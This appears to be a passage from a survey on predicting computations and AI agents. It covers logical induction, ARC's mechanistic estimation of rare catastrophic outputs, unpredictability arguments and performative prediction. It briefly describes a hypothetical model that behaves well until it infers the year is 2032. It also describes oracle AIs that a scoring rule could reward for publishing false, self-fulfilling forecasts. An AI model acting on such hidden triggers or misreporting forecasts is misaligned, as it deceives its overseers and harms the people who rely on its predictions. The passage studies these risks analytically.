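Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to fill that gap with an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day $n$ is the probability assigned to the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. On day $n$, for instance, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

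The traders are computer programs. On day $n$ a trader has an amount of time polynomial in $n$ to write an order, which can depend on all the prices so far. To value its holdings, consider every way of marking sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. If $W$ is one of these markings, $D_n$ is the list of theorems on day $n$ and $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, the possible values are

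$$\Big\{\, W\big(T_1 + \dots + T_n\big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ agrees with } D_n \Big\}.$$

A trader *exploits* the market if these values are bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a market that no such trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarizes this as the condition that no polynomial-time strategy with a finite tolerance for risk can earn unlimited profits.

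Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the deductive process publishes it on day 10. By day 9, a trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 on shares that might be worthless, as far as the published theorems show. From day 10, every share is worth $1. After 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead and has never risked more than $4.50, so this market isn't a logical inductor.

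Traders can also profit without determining which sentences are true. Suppose the process publishes "$A$ or $B$" but never settles either one. Ten shares of $A$ at 20 cents and ten of $B$ at 30 cents cost $5 and must be worth at least $10. A trader doesn't have to interpret $A$ or $B$ to exploit a market that offers those prices forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce prices that no trader exploits. Each day it combines a growing number of traders, each with a budget, into one firm and looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. Without this condition, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no such price, because everyone should buy if the price is below 50 cents, which makes the sentence true, and sell otherwise. A trader whose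 orders change smoothly from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents.

### Forecasting computations before they finish

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and running it on input $n$ takes $2^n$ days. On day $n$, a logical inductor assigns the claim "on input $n$, the output is 0, 1 or 2" a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The same is true of any sequence of provable claims that a program can write down quickly, however long the proofs are.

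If the prices didn't approach $1, a trader could exploit them. Whenever the price of the latest claim fell below 95 cents, the trader would buy one share and wait until the deductive process confirmed the claim before buying again. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than $1 at risk. If the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often, its profits would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the rise in prices to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

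When no efficient trader can tell which claims in a series are true, their prices settle at the fraction that are true. If distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, then moves to $1 or $0 once there has been time to compute the digit. Prices also become consistent across related claims. For the program above, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to total $1 long before the run finishes.

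Similarly, if a machine never halts, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day $n$ to "it halts within $f(n)$ steps" approaches 0 for any computable $f$, even if nobody can prove that the machine runs forever. If Antihydra never halts, the inductor's probabilities would therefore eventually match the view of most Busy Beaver researchers that waiting for it to halt is a waste of time.

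Nobody uses the algorithm for actual forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal", since it works by trying out every possible trader. They also prove that no computable formula can give the time the prices take to become accurate. Suppose a formula gave, for each threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which any provable sentence is priced above that threshold. One could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually fail to exceed one of the thresholds by the given day. This method would always give an answer, which is impossible because provability, like the halting problem, is undecidable.

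The results also describe only long-run behavior. If someone replaced the prices on the first trillion days with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor. Users also cannot direct the algorithm to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who wants a probability for a single computation soon therefore needs another method. Logical induction is best seen as a definition of good guessing about mathematics over time. Its main achievement is to derive, from one condition about betting, many properties that people had proposed separately.

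### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate what they can't prove by treating events as independent until they find a reason not to. The coin-toss model of Antihydra is one such estimate. Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, calls such reasoning deductive if it starts from the structure of the object being studied and inductive if it extends a pattern from cases already checked, though neither kind has to be a proof.

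The standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with a probability of roughly $1/\ln N$. If $n$ and $n + 2$ are independent, the number of twin primes up to $N$ is about

$$\frac{N}{(\ln N)^2}.$$

This estimate grows without limit as $N$ increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. For $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ it gives about 5,200 pairs, while the true number is 8,169. But the same calculation gives about 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by 1, and the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For twin primes, if $n$ is an odd prime, then $n + 2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and for primes becoming rarer as numbers grow, raises the estimate to about 8,250.

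Wu illustrates bad estimates with the number of valid completed Sudoku grids. There are $9^{81}$ ways to fill a 9 × 9 grid with digits. In a valid grid, each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once, and a random row, column or box does so with probability $9!/9^9$. Treating these 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of about 0.00003 valid grids. Wu then fills each box correctly, in $9!^9$ ways, and treats only the row and column conditions as independent, which gives about 15,000 grids. The true number is about $6.7 \times 10^{21}$.

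Wu puts the remaining error down to correlations between rows and columns, but nearly all of it comes from rows that pass through the same three boxes. Those boxes contain each digit three times, so if two of the rows are correct, the third must be as well. Of the $9!^3$ ways to fill three boxes in a line, exactly 948,109,639,680 have three correct rows, a share of about $1.98 \times 10^{-5}$. There are three such lines of boxes across the grid and three down it. If the six lines are independent, the estimate becomes

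$$9!^9 \times (1.98 \times 10^{-5})^6 \approx 6.66 \times 10^{21},$$

which is within about 0.2% of the truth. So the same presumption of independence, applied to the same grid, can be wrong by a factor of $10^{17}$ or almost exactly right. Nothing in the bad calculation shows that it is bad. A person can see that 15,000 is too low only because they know something else about Sudoku.

### Matching random sampling

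ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning dependable enough to replace test runs. Its 2026 overview explains the difference between the two with an example about prime factors. Each whole number from 1 to $2^{30}$ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to find the average score.

If someone checks 1,000 random numbers and 520 of them score +1, the *sampling estimate* is the sample's average, 0.04. A mechanistic estimate, the kind ARC wanted for the AlgZoo networks, first presumes that the scores behave like independent fair coin tosses, which makes the average 0. The 1,000 checked numbers then change only their own contribution to that average, so the estimate becomes $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. If the presumption is right, the true average is probably within a few hundred-thousandths of zero,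 so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times closer to it than the sampling estimate.

ARC noted that the independence assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis implies only the part of the assumption that this estimate needs, which is that the scores cancel about as well as coin tosses would. That part was proved in November. Extrapolating from checked cases can go badly wrong with these scores. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, from 2 onwards, the running total of the scores never rises above zero. The first exception is at 906,150,257.

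ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, given the right explanation of a system's structure, a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random runs. Let $M$ be a network or other program that takes two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The task is to estimate the average of $M(c, x)$ over $x$. According to ARC, for every $M$ there is an explanation $\pi$, no longer than a constant times the length of $M$'s list of weights, and an estimator $G$ that meets two conditions for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

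$$\text{running time of } G = O\!\left(\frac{\text{Time}(M)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\; \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M(c,x)\big].$$

Random runs meet the same two conditions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, sampling takes $1/\varepsilon^2 = 10{,}000$ runs, and the expected squared error of the average is the variance of a single run divided by 10,000. The context is included because, without it, the explanation could consist of the answer. $G$ must also be mechanistic, but ARC has no formal definition of that word, so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle.

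ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some systems have no structure to use. Suppose a program reads 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and they do so without any pattern. The only way to learn the average output is to check all 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. If there is time to check 512 of them, a mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than a sampling one.

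### Rare events

The attraction of structure is clearest when an event is too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose a detector labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

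Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to see one case. ARC's estimate needs about a million runs for each condition, or 3 million in all.

Three million runs is an order-of-magnitude figure and would usually be too few in practice. A condition with a one-in-a-million chance has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million runs, so about three times out of four, at least one of the three conditions fails to appear and the estimate is zero. With 100 million runs for each condition, the error in the product falls to about 17%, and the total number of runs is still about three billion times smaller than $10^{18}$.

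The independence matters far more. If one input in a billion triggered all three conditions through some shared cause, each condition would still hold for about one input in a million, but the probability of a catastrophe would be $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. Three million test runs would have a 0.3% chance of including such an input. In ARC's example, somebody has already worked out from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, which is the only difficult step.

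The matching sampling principle would not guarantee good estimates of rare events either. For an event with probability $p$, the variance of a single run is about $p$, so the principle allows a typical error of $\varepsilon\sqrt{p}$. With $p = 10^{-18}$ and a million runs' worth of computing ($\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$), that error is $10^{-12}$, a million times $p$. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

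### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has tested the idea most thoroughly on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate a network's average output over random inputs without running the network. Each network had several hidden layers of $n$ units, with every weight chosen at random. Each estimate is for one particular network with known weights, not for a typical random one.

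For example, we can calculate the average output of a single unit without trying any inputs. Suppose the unit multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the products, and each input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If the unit then replaces negative results with 0, its average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99.

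This gets harder in the next layer, because the units' outputs are no longer normal and units that share inputs are correlated. Wu and colleagues describe each layer by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the outputs depart from one. The method tracks cumulants up to some order $K$, ignores most of the rest, and works forward one layer at a time. The average squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows, so with $K = 3$, doubling the width cuts the error by a factor of eight.

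This depends on treating repeated units correctly. Two different units in a wide layer are almost uncorrelated, so a rough formula for their relationship causes little error. But a unit is perfectly correlated with itself, and the same formula leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the layer gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the corrections for this, the method lost its advantage.

For networks with a fixed number of layers, the best version of the method provably reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, while sampling takes $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. The proof requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most of order $1/n^2$. It covers smooth polynomial units but not the usual kind, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The experiments used the usual kind, in layers 256 units wide. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the method's squared error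 was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a unit near the end of the network exceeds a high threshold, with about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. Estimating a probability $p$ by sampling $N$ runs gives a typical error of $\sqrt{p/N}$, which is larger than $p$ when $p$ is below $1/N$, so guessing zero is then better than sampling. The mechanistic estimate was typically within 30% of the true probability even at about two in a million, which is 100 times lower than $1/N$.

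The savings are in arithmetic operations. ARC says its method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise.

### Explanations for algorithms to use

As with AlgZoo, ARC will accept explanations that no person can read, as long as an algorithm can use them, for example to calculate how often a network does something dangerous. De Prony's human calculators similarly extended tables of functions they had never studied, but somebody above them understood the formulas, whereas there might be nobody who understands the explanations ARC would accept.

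ARC doesn't require the algorithm to be able to check the explanation the way anyone can check the factors of RSA-896, though such a check would be reassuring. Suppose a training procedure tries a huge number of candidate networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. A program that monitored the training can report this, but it may have no short way to prove it. ARC estimates that requiring checkable explanations could multiply the running time by the number of weights, so a network with a million weights could need a million times as much computing.

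ARC proposes instead to produce the explanation during training. One program adjusts the weights while another, which takes about as long to run, records the structure that each adjustment adds. ARC hopes to prove a guarantee about the average squared error over the random choices made in training. No more than 1% of trained networks can have a squared error over 100 times the average, but the owner of a single network couldn't tell from the guarantee whether theirs is one of them.

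### Finding the structure in trained networks

A good explanation may exist and still be impossible to find. ARC's work relies on what it calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that whenever a system does something very unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason. The Sudoku estimate fits this principle well, since its enormous error has a one-sentence explanation. But ARC also points out that most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated so that no efficient method learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If training or an attacker could scramble a network's weights in this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. This is the main reason ARC wants to watch training, though that offers little to someone who has only downloaded the weights.

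The few results for trained networks are mixed. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work with Gabriel Wu, Hilton (2025) described tests on small language models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next word would be a particular unlikely word, with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the correct answers came from a billion runs.

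The best method that looked inside the models split the final internal state of each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so a hundred thousand runs give ten billion combinations. It assumes that the two parts are independent. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than *importance sampling*, which makes little use of a model's structure. Importance sampling favors inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this bias. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as it would be in plain sampling counts as a thousandth of a case.

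Hilton expects importance sampling to fail in the cases that matter most. He imagines a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers would have to write documents that lead it to infer this, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in fake newspapers. Someone who could see the branch inside the model that triggers the change wouldn't need convincing documents. This is a good reason to work on structural methods, but it is not yet evidence that they can find such a branch.

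Gabriel Wu had a clearer success with small recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time. A network's accuracy changes in jumps as its weights change, so ordinary training improves a smoother substitute instead. Wu estimated the accuracy from the weights and trained the networks to raise that estimate, which often made them more accurate than training on the standard substitute did. Wilson Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

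According to ARC, the method for random networks doesn't simply carry over to trained ones. When the weights are random, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can make particular high-order ones important. There are far too many of these to track them all, so the method needs a way to identify the ones that matter. ARC has made partial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. The 2026 overview, which gives only its author's personal views, says that good examples on simple models would be a huge win and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

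## Predicting an agent that is more capable or that reacts to the prediction

ARC's estimates depend on a network's structure, not its skill, and the network never receives the estimate. But some agents are more skilled than the people predicting them, as chess engines are, and some can react to the prediction, as voters can after reading opinion polls. Several writers have argued that either condition makes prediction impossible in principle.

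### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. It has three premises:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Anyone who can predict all of an agent's decisions can make the same decisions.
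3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as an agent is as smart as that agent.

No person could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.

The definition compares the machine with a person who has no machine to help them. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, makes this explicit by claiming only that people who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

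Anyone who can predict an agent's every decision can generally make the same decisions by copying the predictions, but only if they finish each prediction in time. A commenter on Arbital asks whether people could work out the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and had about three minutes for a typical move. A person who examined one position a second, eight hours a day, would need about 3,400 years per move.

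The premise that making the same decisions takes the same intelligence is much less plausible. Suppose a novice runs a copy of a chess engine on a phone, with the same settings and the same random numbers. The novice can predict and play every move without understanding any of them, so the premise is false unless running the copy makes the novice as smart as the engine. Either way, the proof doesn't rule out predicting an agent by running a copy. The copy does need the same inputs as the original, which are easy to supply in chess but hard to supply for an agent that will answer emails that haven't been written yet.

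Also, the conclusion is only that a person cannot predict *all* the decisions. A club player can often guess a chess engine's next move, such as when it recaptures a queen, and still lose every game because of the few moves they didn't foresee.

In some games, people can predict a perfect player's moves exactly. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. With piles of three, four and five, the only move that guarantees a win is to take two from the pile of three. Anyone who knows the theory of Nim can predict this move from a player who is determined to win and knows how, however intelligent that player is. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* accepts this exception for simple, closed domains where people already know the best play.

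*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* restates the proof in terms of models of the world. More intelligent agents have better models, so a less intelligent predictor would have to reproduce a better model using a worse one. But a predictor doesn't need to know everything the agent knows. Someone who has noticed that an engine always gives the same reply to a certain opening can predict that reply without knowing why it is good. The essay also considers whether a predictor could make up for a worse model by being faster or simpler, and answers that intelligent agents are under pressure to be fast and simple too. That may be true in most cases, but it can't support a proof of impossibility.

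### Knowing the result but not the moves

As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its actions and more sure of their result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named this *Vingean uncertainty* after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Vinge's editor, John Campbell, rejected it and told him that nobody could write that story. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving to the airport. Someone who trusts the friend's knowledge of the city can predict where the car will end up, but not which turns it will take.

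An observer can know the result of a game better than the moves that produce it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, the observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about the next move of both players, but very different expectations about who will win.

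A simplified game shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each of 40 turns offers two plausible moves, one sound and one losing, and the observer can't tell them apart, so they give each a probability of 50%. Deep Blue always finds the sound move. RandomBlue, which picks moves using the observer's probabilities, has less than one chance in a trillion of getting through all 40 turns without a losing move. The difference arises because Deep Blue's choices, unlike RandomBlue's, depend on which moves are sound, which the rules of chess already determine even though the observer hasn't worked it out.

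The observer should also react differently to surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason the observer missed, so the observer should expect to do worse. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Predicting the result this way requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers knew this because they wrote the criterion it used to choose moves, but the makers of a trained system may not know its goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot trained to find the red square in a labyrinth. It might have learned to solve labyrinths or to prefer red floors, in which case it could start painting the ground if given red paint. Its record in the labyrinth fits both possibilities. The prediction that such a system will achieve its goal is probably correct, but nobody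 can use it to predict what will happen without knowing the goal.

Prediction also depends on the range of actions open to the agent. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. Such confidence is reasonable when people know all the ways a system can affect the world, but less so when an agent may be able to use facts they don't know. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies open to people in the twentieth, though both were equally human.

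Yampolskiy's argument shows only that an unaided person can't predict every move of an agent that outplays them, unless they already know the best moves. He accepts that people can predict overall outcomes and do better than chance on the details. His conclusion that completely safe AI is impossible doesn't follow, because a programmer may be unable to predict any of a chess program's moves and still be able to prove that every one will be legal.

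### A machine that does the opposite

A machine can also be hard to predict without being clever. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a forecast of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. The whole program is:

```
read forecast
if forecast is "green": flash red
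if forecast is "red": flash green
```

This machine is deterministic, so anyone who sees which forecast goes in, and keeps their own prediction from the machine, will be right every time. But no forecast fed to the machine can be right, because there are only two possible forecasts and both are wrong. More data or a faster computer wouldn't help. The program that defeats any proposed halting decider works the same way.

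Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put this in symbols. Let $P$ be the forecast and $A$ the action, each 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires $P = A$, while the machine ensures that $A = \text{not-}P$. Together these give

$$P = \text{not-}P,$$

which has no solution. Suppose the forecaster says 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Then everyone, including the forecaster, can work out that it will say 0 and the machine will do 1. The forecaster knows what will happen, but can't make its official forecast match.

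More generally, if the action depends on the forecast through some rule $f$, a correct forecast has to satisfy $P = f(P)$. With two lights there are four possible rules:

| Machine | Told "green" | Told "red" | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | red | green | none |
| Does as forecast | green | red | both |
| Ignores the forecast | green | green | "green" |
| Ignores the forecast | red | red | "red" |

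Three of the four rules allow a correct forecast, although Rummens and Cuypers say that such equations generally have no solution and treat the machine that does what is forecast as an exception. With $n$ possible outcomes, the share of rules that make every forecast wrong is $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which approaches about 37% as $n$ grows. This count doesn't show which reactions are common in practice, but it gives no reason to expect that most of them make a correct forecast impossible.

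### From Popper to the paradox of predictability

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the forces and the position of everything in nature at one moment and can calculate the entire future. The *paradox of predictability* arises when such an intelligence is part of the world it predicts and has to show its forecast to a machine that does the opposite.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor can't fully predict its own future. In Rummens and Cuypers's summary, two of his three arguments concern how hard it is for a predictor to hold a complete description of itself. In the third, he uses Gödel's theorem to find a mathematical question about the predictor's own consistency, and claims that the predictor can't tell in advance whether it will be able to answer it. Rummens and Cuypers object that a better predictor could respond to every such question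 with an error message, which is easy to foresee.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) described a person who wants above all to prove a prediction of their choice wrong. This chooser has the same information as the predictor and enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation. Even if the predictor keeps the forecast secret, the chooser will work it out and do something else. Scriven concluded that human choices can be unpredictable in principle, even if each has a cause and people can explain it afterwards.

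In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. To predict the choice, the predictor has to work out what the chooser will calculate, and the chooser has to work out what the predictor will calculate. If each needs at least one more step than the other takes, they can't both finish, because a predictor taking $p$ steps and a chooser taking $c$ would need $p \ge c + 1$ and $c \ge p + 1$, which is impossible. For any predictor, there could be a chooser with enough computing power to avoid being predicted, and for any chooser, there could be a predictor with enough to predict it. Scriven's argument doesn't show that a single chooser could avoid prediction by every predictor, which is what he needed.

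The box with two lights avoids this race because someone gives it the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers also require the forecast to arrive at a fixed time before the action, so a very fast predictor can't succeed by withholding the forecast until the machine can no longer respond.

Philosophers still disagree about what the paradox shows. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* uses it to refute "scientific determinism", while Syrakos's *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (2024) argues against using it to show that a deterministic universe is unpredictable. Much of the disagreement depends on definitions. Popper used "scientific determinism" for the view that someone inside the world could predict any event as precisely as they like, and the box refutes that view. It doesn't refute the claim that the rules and the starting point fix every outcome. The argument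 even relies on the box always following its rules.

Ismael adds that determinism doesn't imply that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world. To be certain what will happen here in a year, someone would need to know about everything within a light-year, and information from the edge of that region takes the whole year to arrive. This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could exist, but it doesn't explain the box, whose three-line program anyone can know completely. Ismael's other explanation, that the forecast is one of the causes of the event it describes, does account for the box.

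Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, seeks a deeper explanation. He argues that the laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens, so a predictor with such a machine in its future can't yet know them. That is a broad metaphysical conclusion to draw from a box with two lights. He also discusses Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin's view that nothing needs explaining, because the situation is logically impossible. They seem to be right, at least for formal processes. The paradox limits which forecasts someone can disclose and still be correct, but it isn't evidence against determinism.

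### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

Many people and systems react to forecasts without trying to defy them. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even though it changes what people do.

Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. For every percentage point above 50 that a poll predicts, a quarter of a point's worth of supporters stay at home. If $p$ is the published share, the actual share is

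$$f(p) = 0.60 - 0.25\,(p - 0.50).$$

A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 57.5%. Publishing 57.5% doesn't work either, since the result would then be about 58.1%. The pollster can avoid an endless series of corrections by solving $p = f(p)$, where $f(p)$ is the candidate's share if the pollster publishes $p$. The solution is 58%, so if the pollster publishes 58%, the candidate gets 58%. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani complained that a critic who started from this kind of regress had misunderstood their theorem.

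Such a *fixed point* always exists if $f$ is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result. The result must be between 0% and 100%, so it is at least as high as the forecast when the forecast is 0%, and no higher than the forecast when the forecast is 100%. The two must therefore be equal somewhere in that range. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

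Scriven objected that reactions to election forecasts may jump at 50%, because that is where the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate gets 48% if the poll predicts a win and 52% otherwise. No published figure can then be correct, because predicting a win leads to a loss and any other prediction leads to a win. Similarly, the box with two lights has no fixed point because there is nothing between red and green. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

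When there is no fixed point, a forecaster can still say what would happen under each condition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops this approach. For the box, the forecast is "red if told green, and green if told red", which stays correct even if someone paints it on the lid. Scriven notes that a person with $n$ options can falsify at most $n - 1$ conflicting predictions, so even someone who hates being predicted can't defy them all. However, observers can test a conditional forecast only for the condition that occurs.

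Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may have a reason to publish a different one. The Brier score rewards honesty if forecasts don't affect events, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that it can reward dishonesty when they do. Suppose publishing a probability $p$ that a bank will fail makes the true probability $0.3 + 0.5p$, because worried customers withdraw their money. The correct forecast is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.48 (lower is better). But a forecast of 100% raises the true probability to 80% and gives an expected score of 0.40, because it makes the outcome more certain. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore publish a false forecast and make the bank more likely to fail. Proposed "oracle" AI systems, which would only make predictions, could have the same incentive if their designers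 train them on such a score.

### Predicting oneself

A system that predicts its own behaviour always has access to the prediction. The physicist David Wolpert proved a related general limit on what he calls inference devices, which include anything that observes, predicts or remembers. *Laplace's Demon* (2014) illustrates the limit with a yes-or-no question for Laplace's intelligence: "Will you answer no to this question?" Whichever answer it gives, the correct answer is the other one.

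The result holds under any laws of physics and for any amount of computing power. But it guarantees only that each device gets some question about its own answer wrong, and another device could answer that question correctly. It gives no reason to think that the first device will be bad at predicting eclipses, or even most of its own behaviour.

Ismael points out that self-reference can help prediction as well as hinder it. A device asked "will your answer be yes?" can give either answer and be correct. People are often in this position. Someone who says "I'll take the train tomorrow" can make the prediction true by acting on it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) contrasts a professor who predicts that he will put off writing a review with people who predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. It argues against the idea, inherited from Kant, that predicting and deciding belong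 to separate standpoints.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the limits of self-prediction to argue that no simple method can predict whether an advanced AI will behave safely. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates. If a simple method could predict whether the system's behaviour would be safe, the system could use that method on itself and learn the result early, which would contradict the assumption.

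This argument doesn't adequately separate knowing something about a decision from knowing the decision itself. A person choosing dinner from a menu can be sure in advance that they won't order a dish that isn't listed, and still have to decide among the dishes that are. Similarly, a safety prediction could rule out some actions without identifying the one the agent will choose. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that an outside observer with enough computing power could in principle predict a deliberation, so at most their argument rules out simple methods that give certainty.

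Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that an agent can't in general determine how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. To find its exact prediction horizon in a chaotic system, the agent would have to check that its errors stay acceptably small from every starting state and at every time up to the horizon. Ganguly claims that this amounts to solving the halting problem.

The proof is only a sketch, and this step doesn't work as it stands. There is no general limit on how long one must wait to learn whether a program halts, but chaos limits how far ahead an agent can predict. An agent that knows its initial error and how fast errors grow therefore has only a limited stretch of time to examine.

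A similar claim is true without chaos. Suppose an agent always predicts that a lamp will stay off, and the lamp's controller runs a program and turns the lamp on if the program stops. The agent's predictions stay correct forever exactly when the program never stops, so an algorithm that could find the horizon for every possible program would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. An agent may still know its horizon in a particular environment, and people can measure it by comparing forecasts with results, as meteorologists do. Ganguly suggests that his limits on prediction may help explain why language models drift in long chains of reasoning, but he calls this an illustration and offers no experiments.

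For real systems, the hardest case is probably an agent that is both more capable than the predictor and motivated to defy it. In Lewis and Richardson's race, the side that can do more computing wins, and this would often be the more capable agent. Keeping the forecast secret wouldn't help if the agent had the predictor's data and could repeat the calculation. The predictor could also keep some of the data secret, but Scriven warns that acting on a secret advantage tends to reveal it. The agent could also choose at random among $n$ equally attractive options, which would leave the predictor with one chance in $n$ of being right.

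Most goals don't give an agent a reason to prove forecasts wrong, though. If a chess engine were given a forecast that it would beat a novice, it would have no reason to lose.

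## What can be verified and assured about automated systems

Verifying a system means establishing, by proof or exhaustive check, that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. This can be possible even when the system's behavior can't be predicted. For example, a chess program's moves can be provably legal even though they are unpredictable. Several recent papers argue that verification, like prediction, is impossible for advanced AI, usually because of Rice's theorem.

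### From Rice's theorem to AI safety

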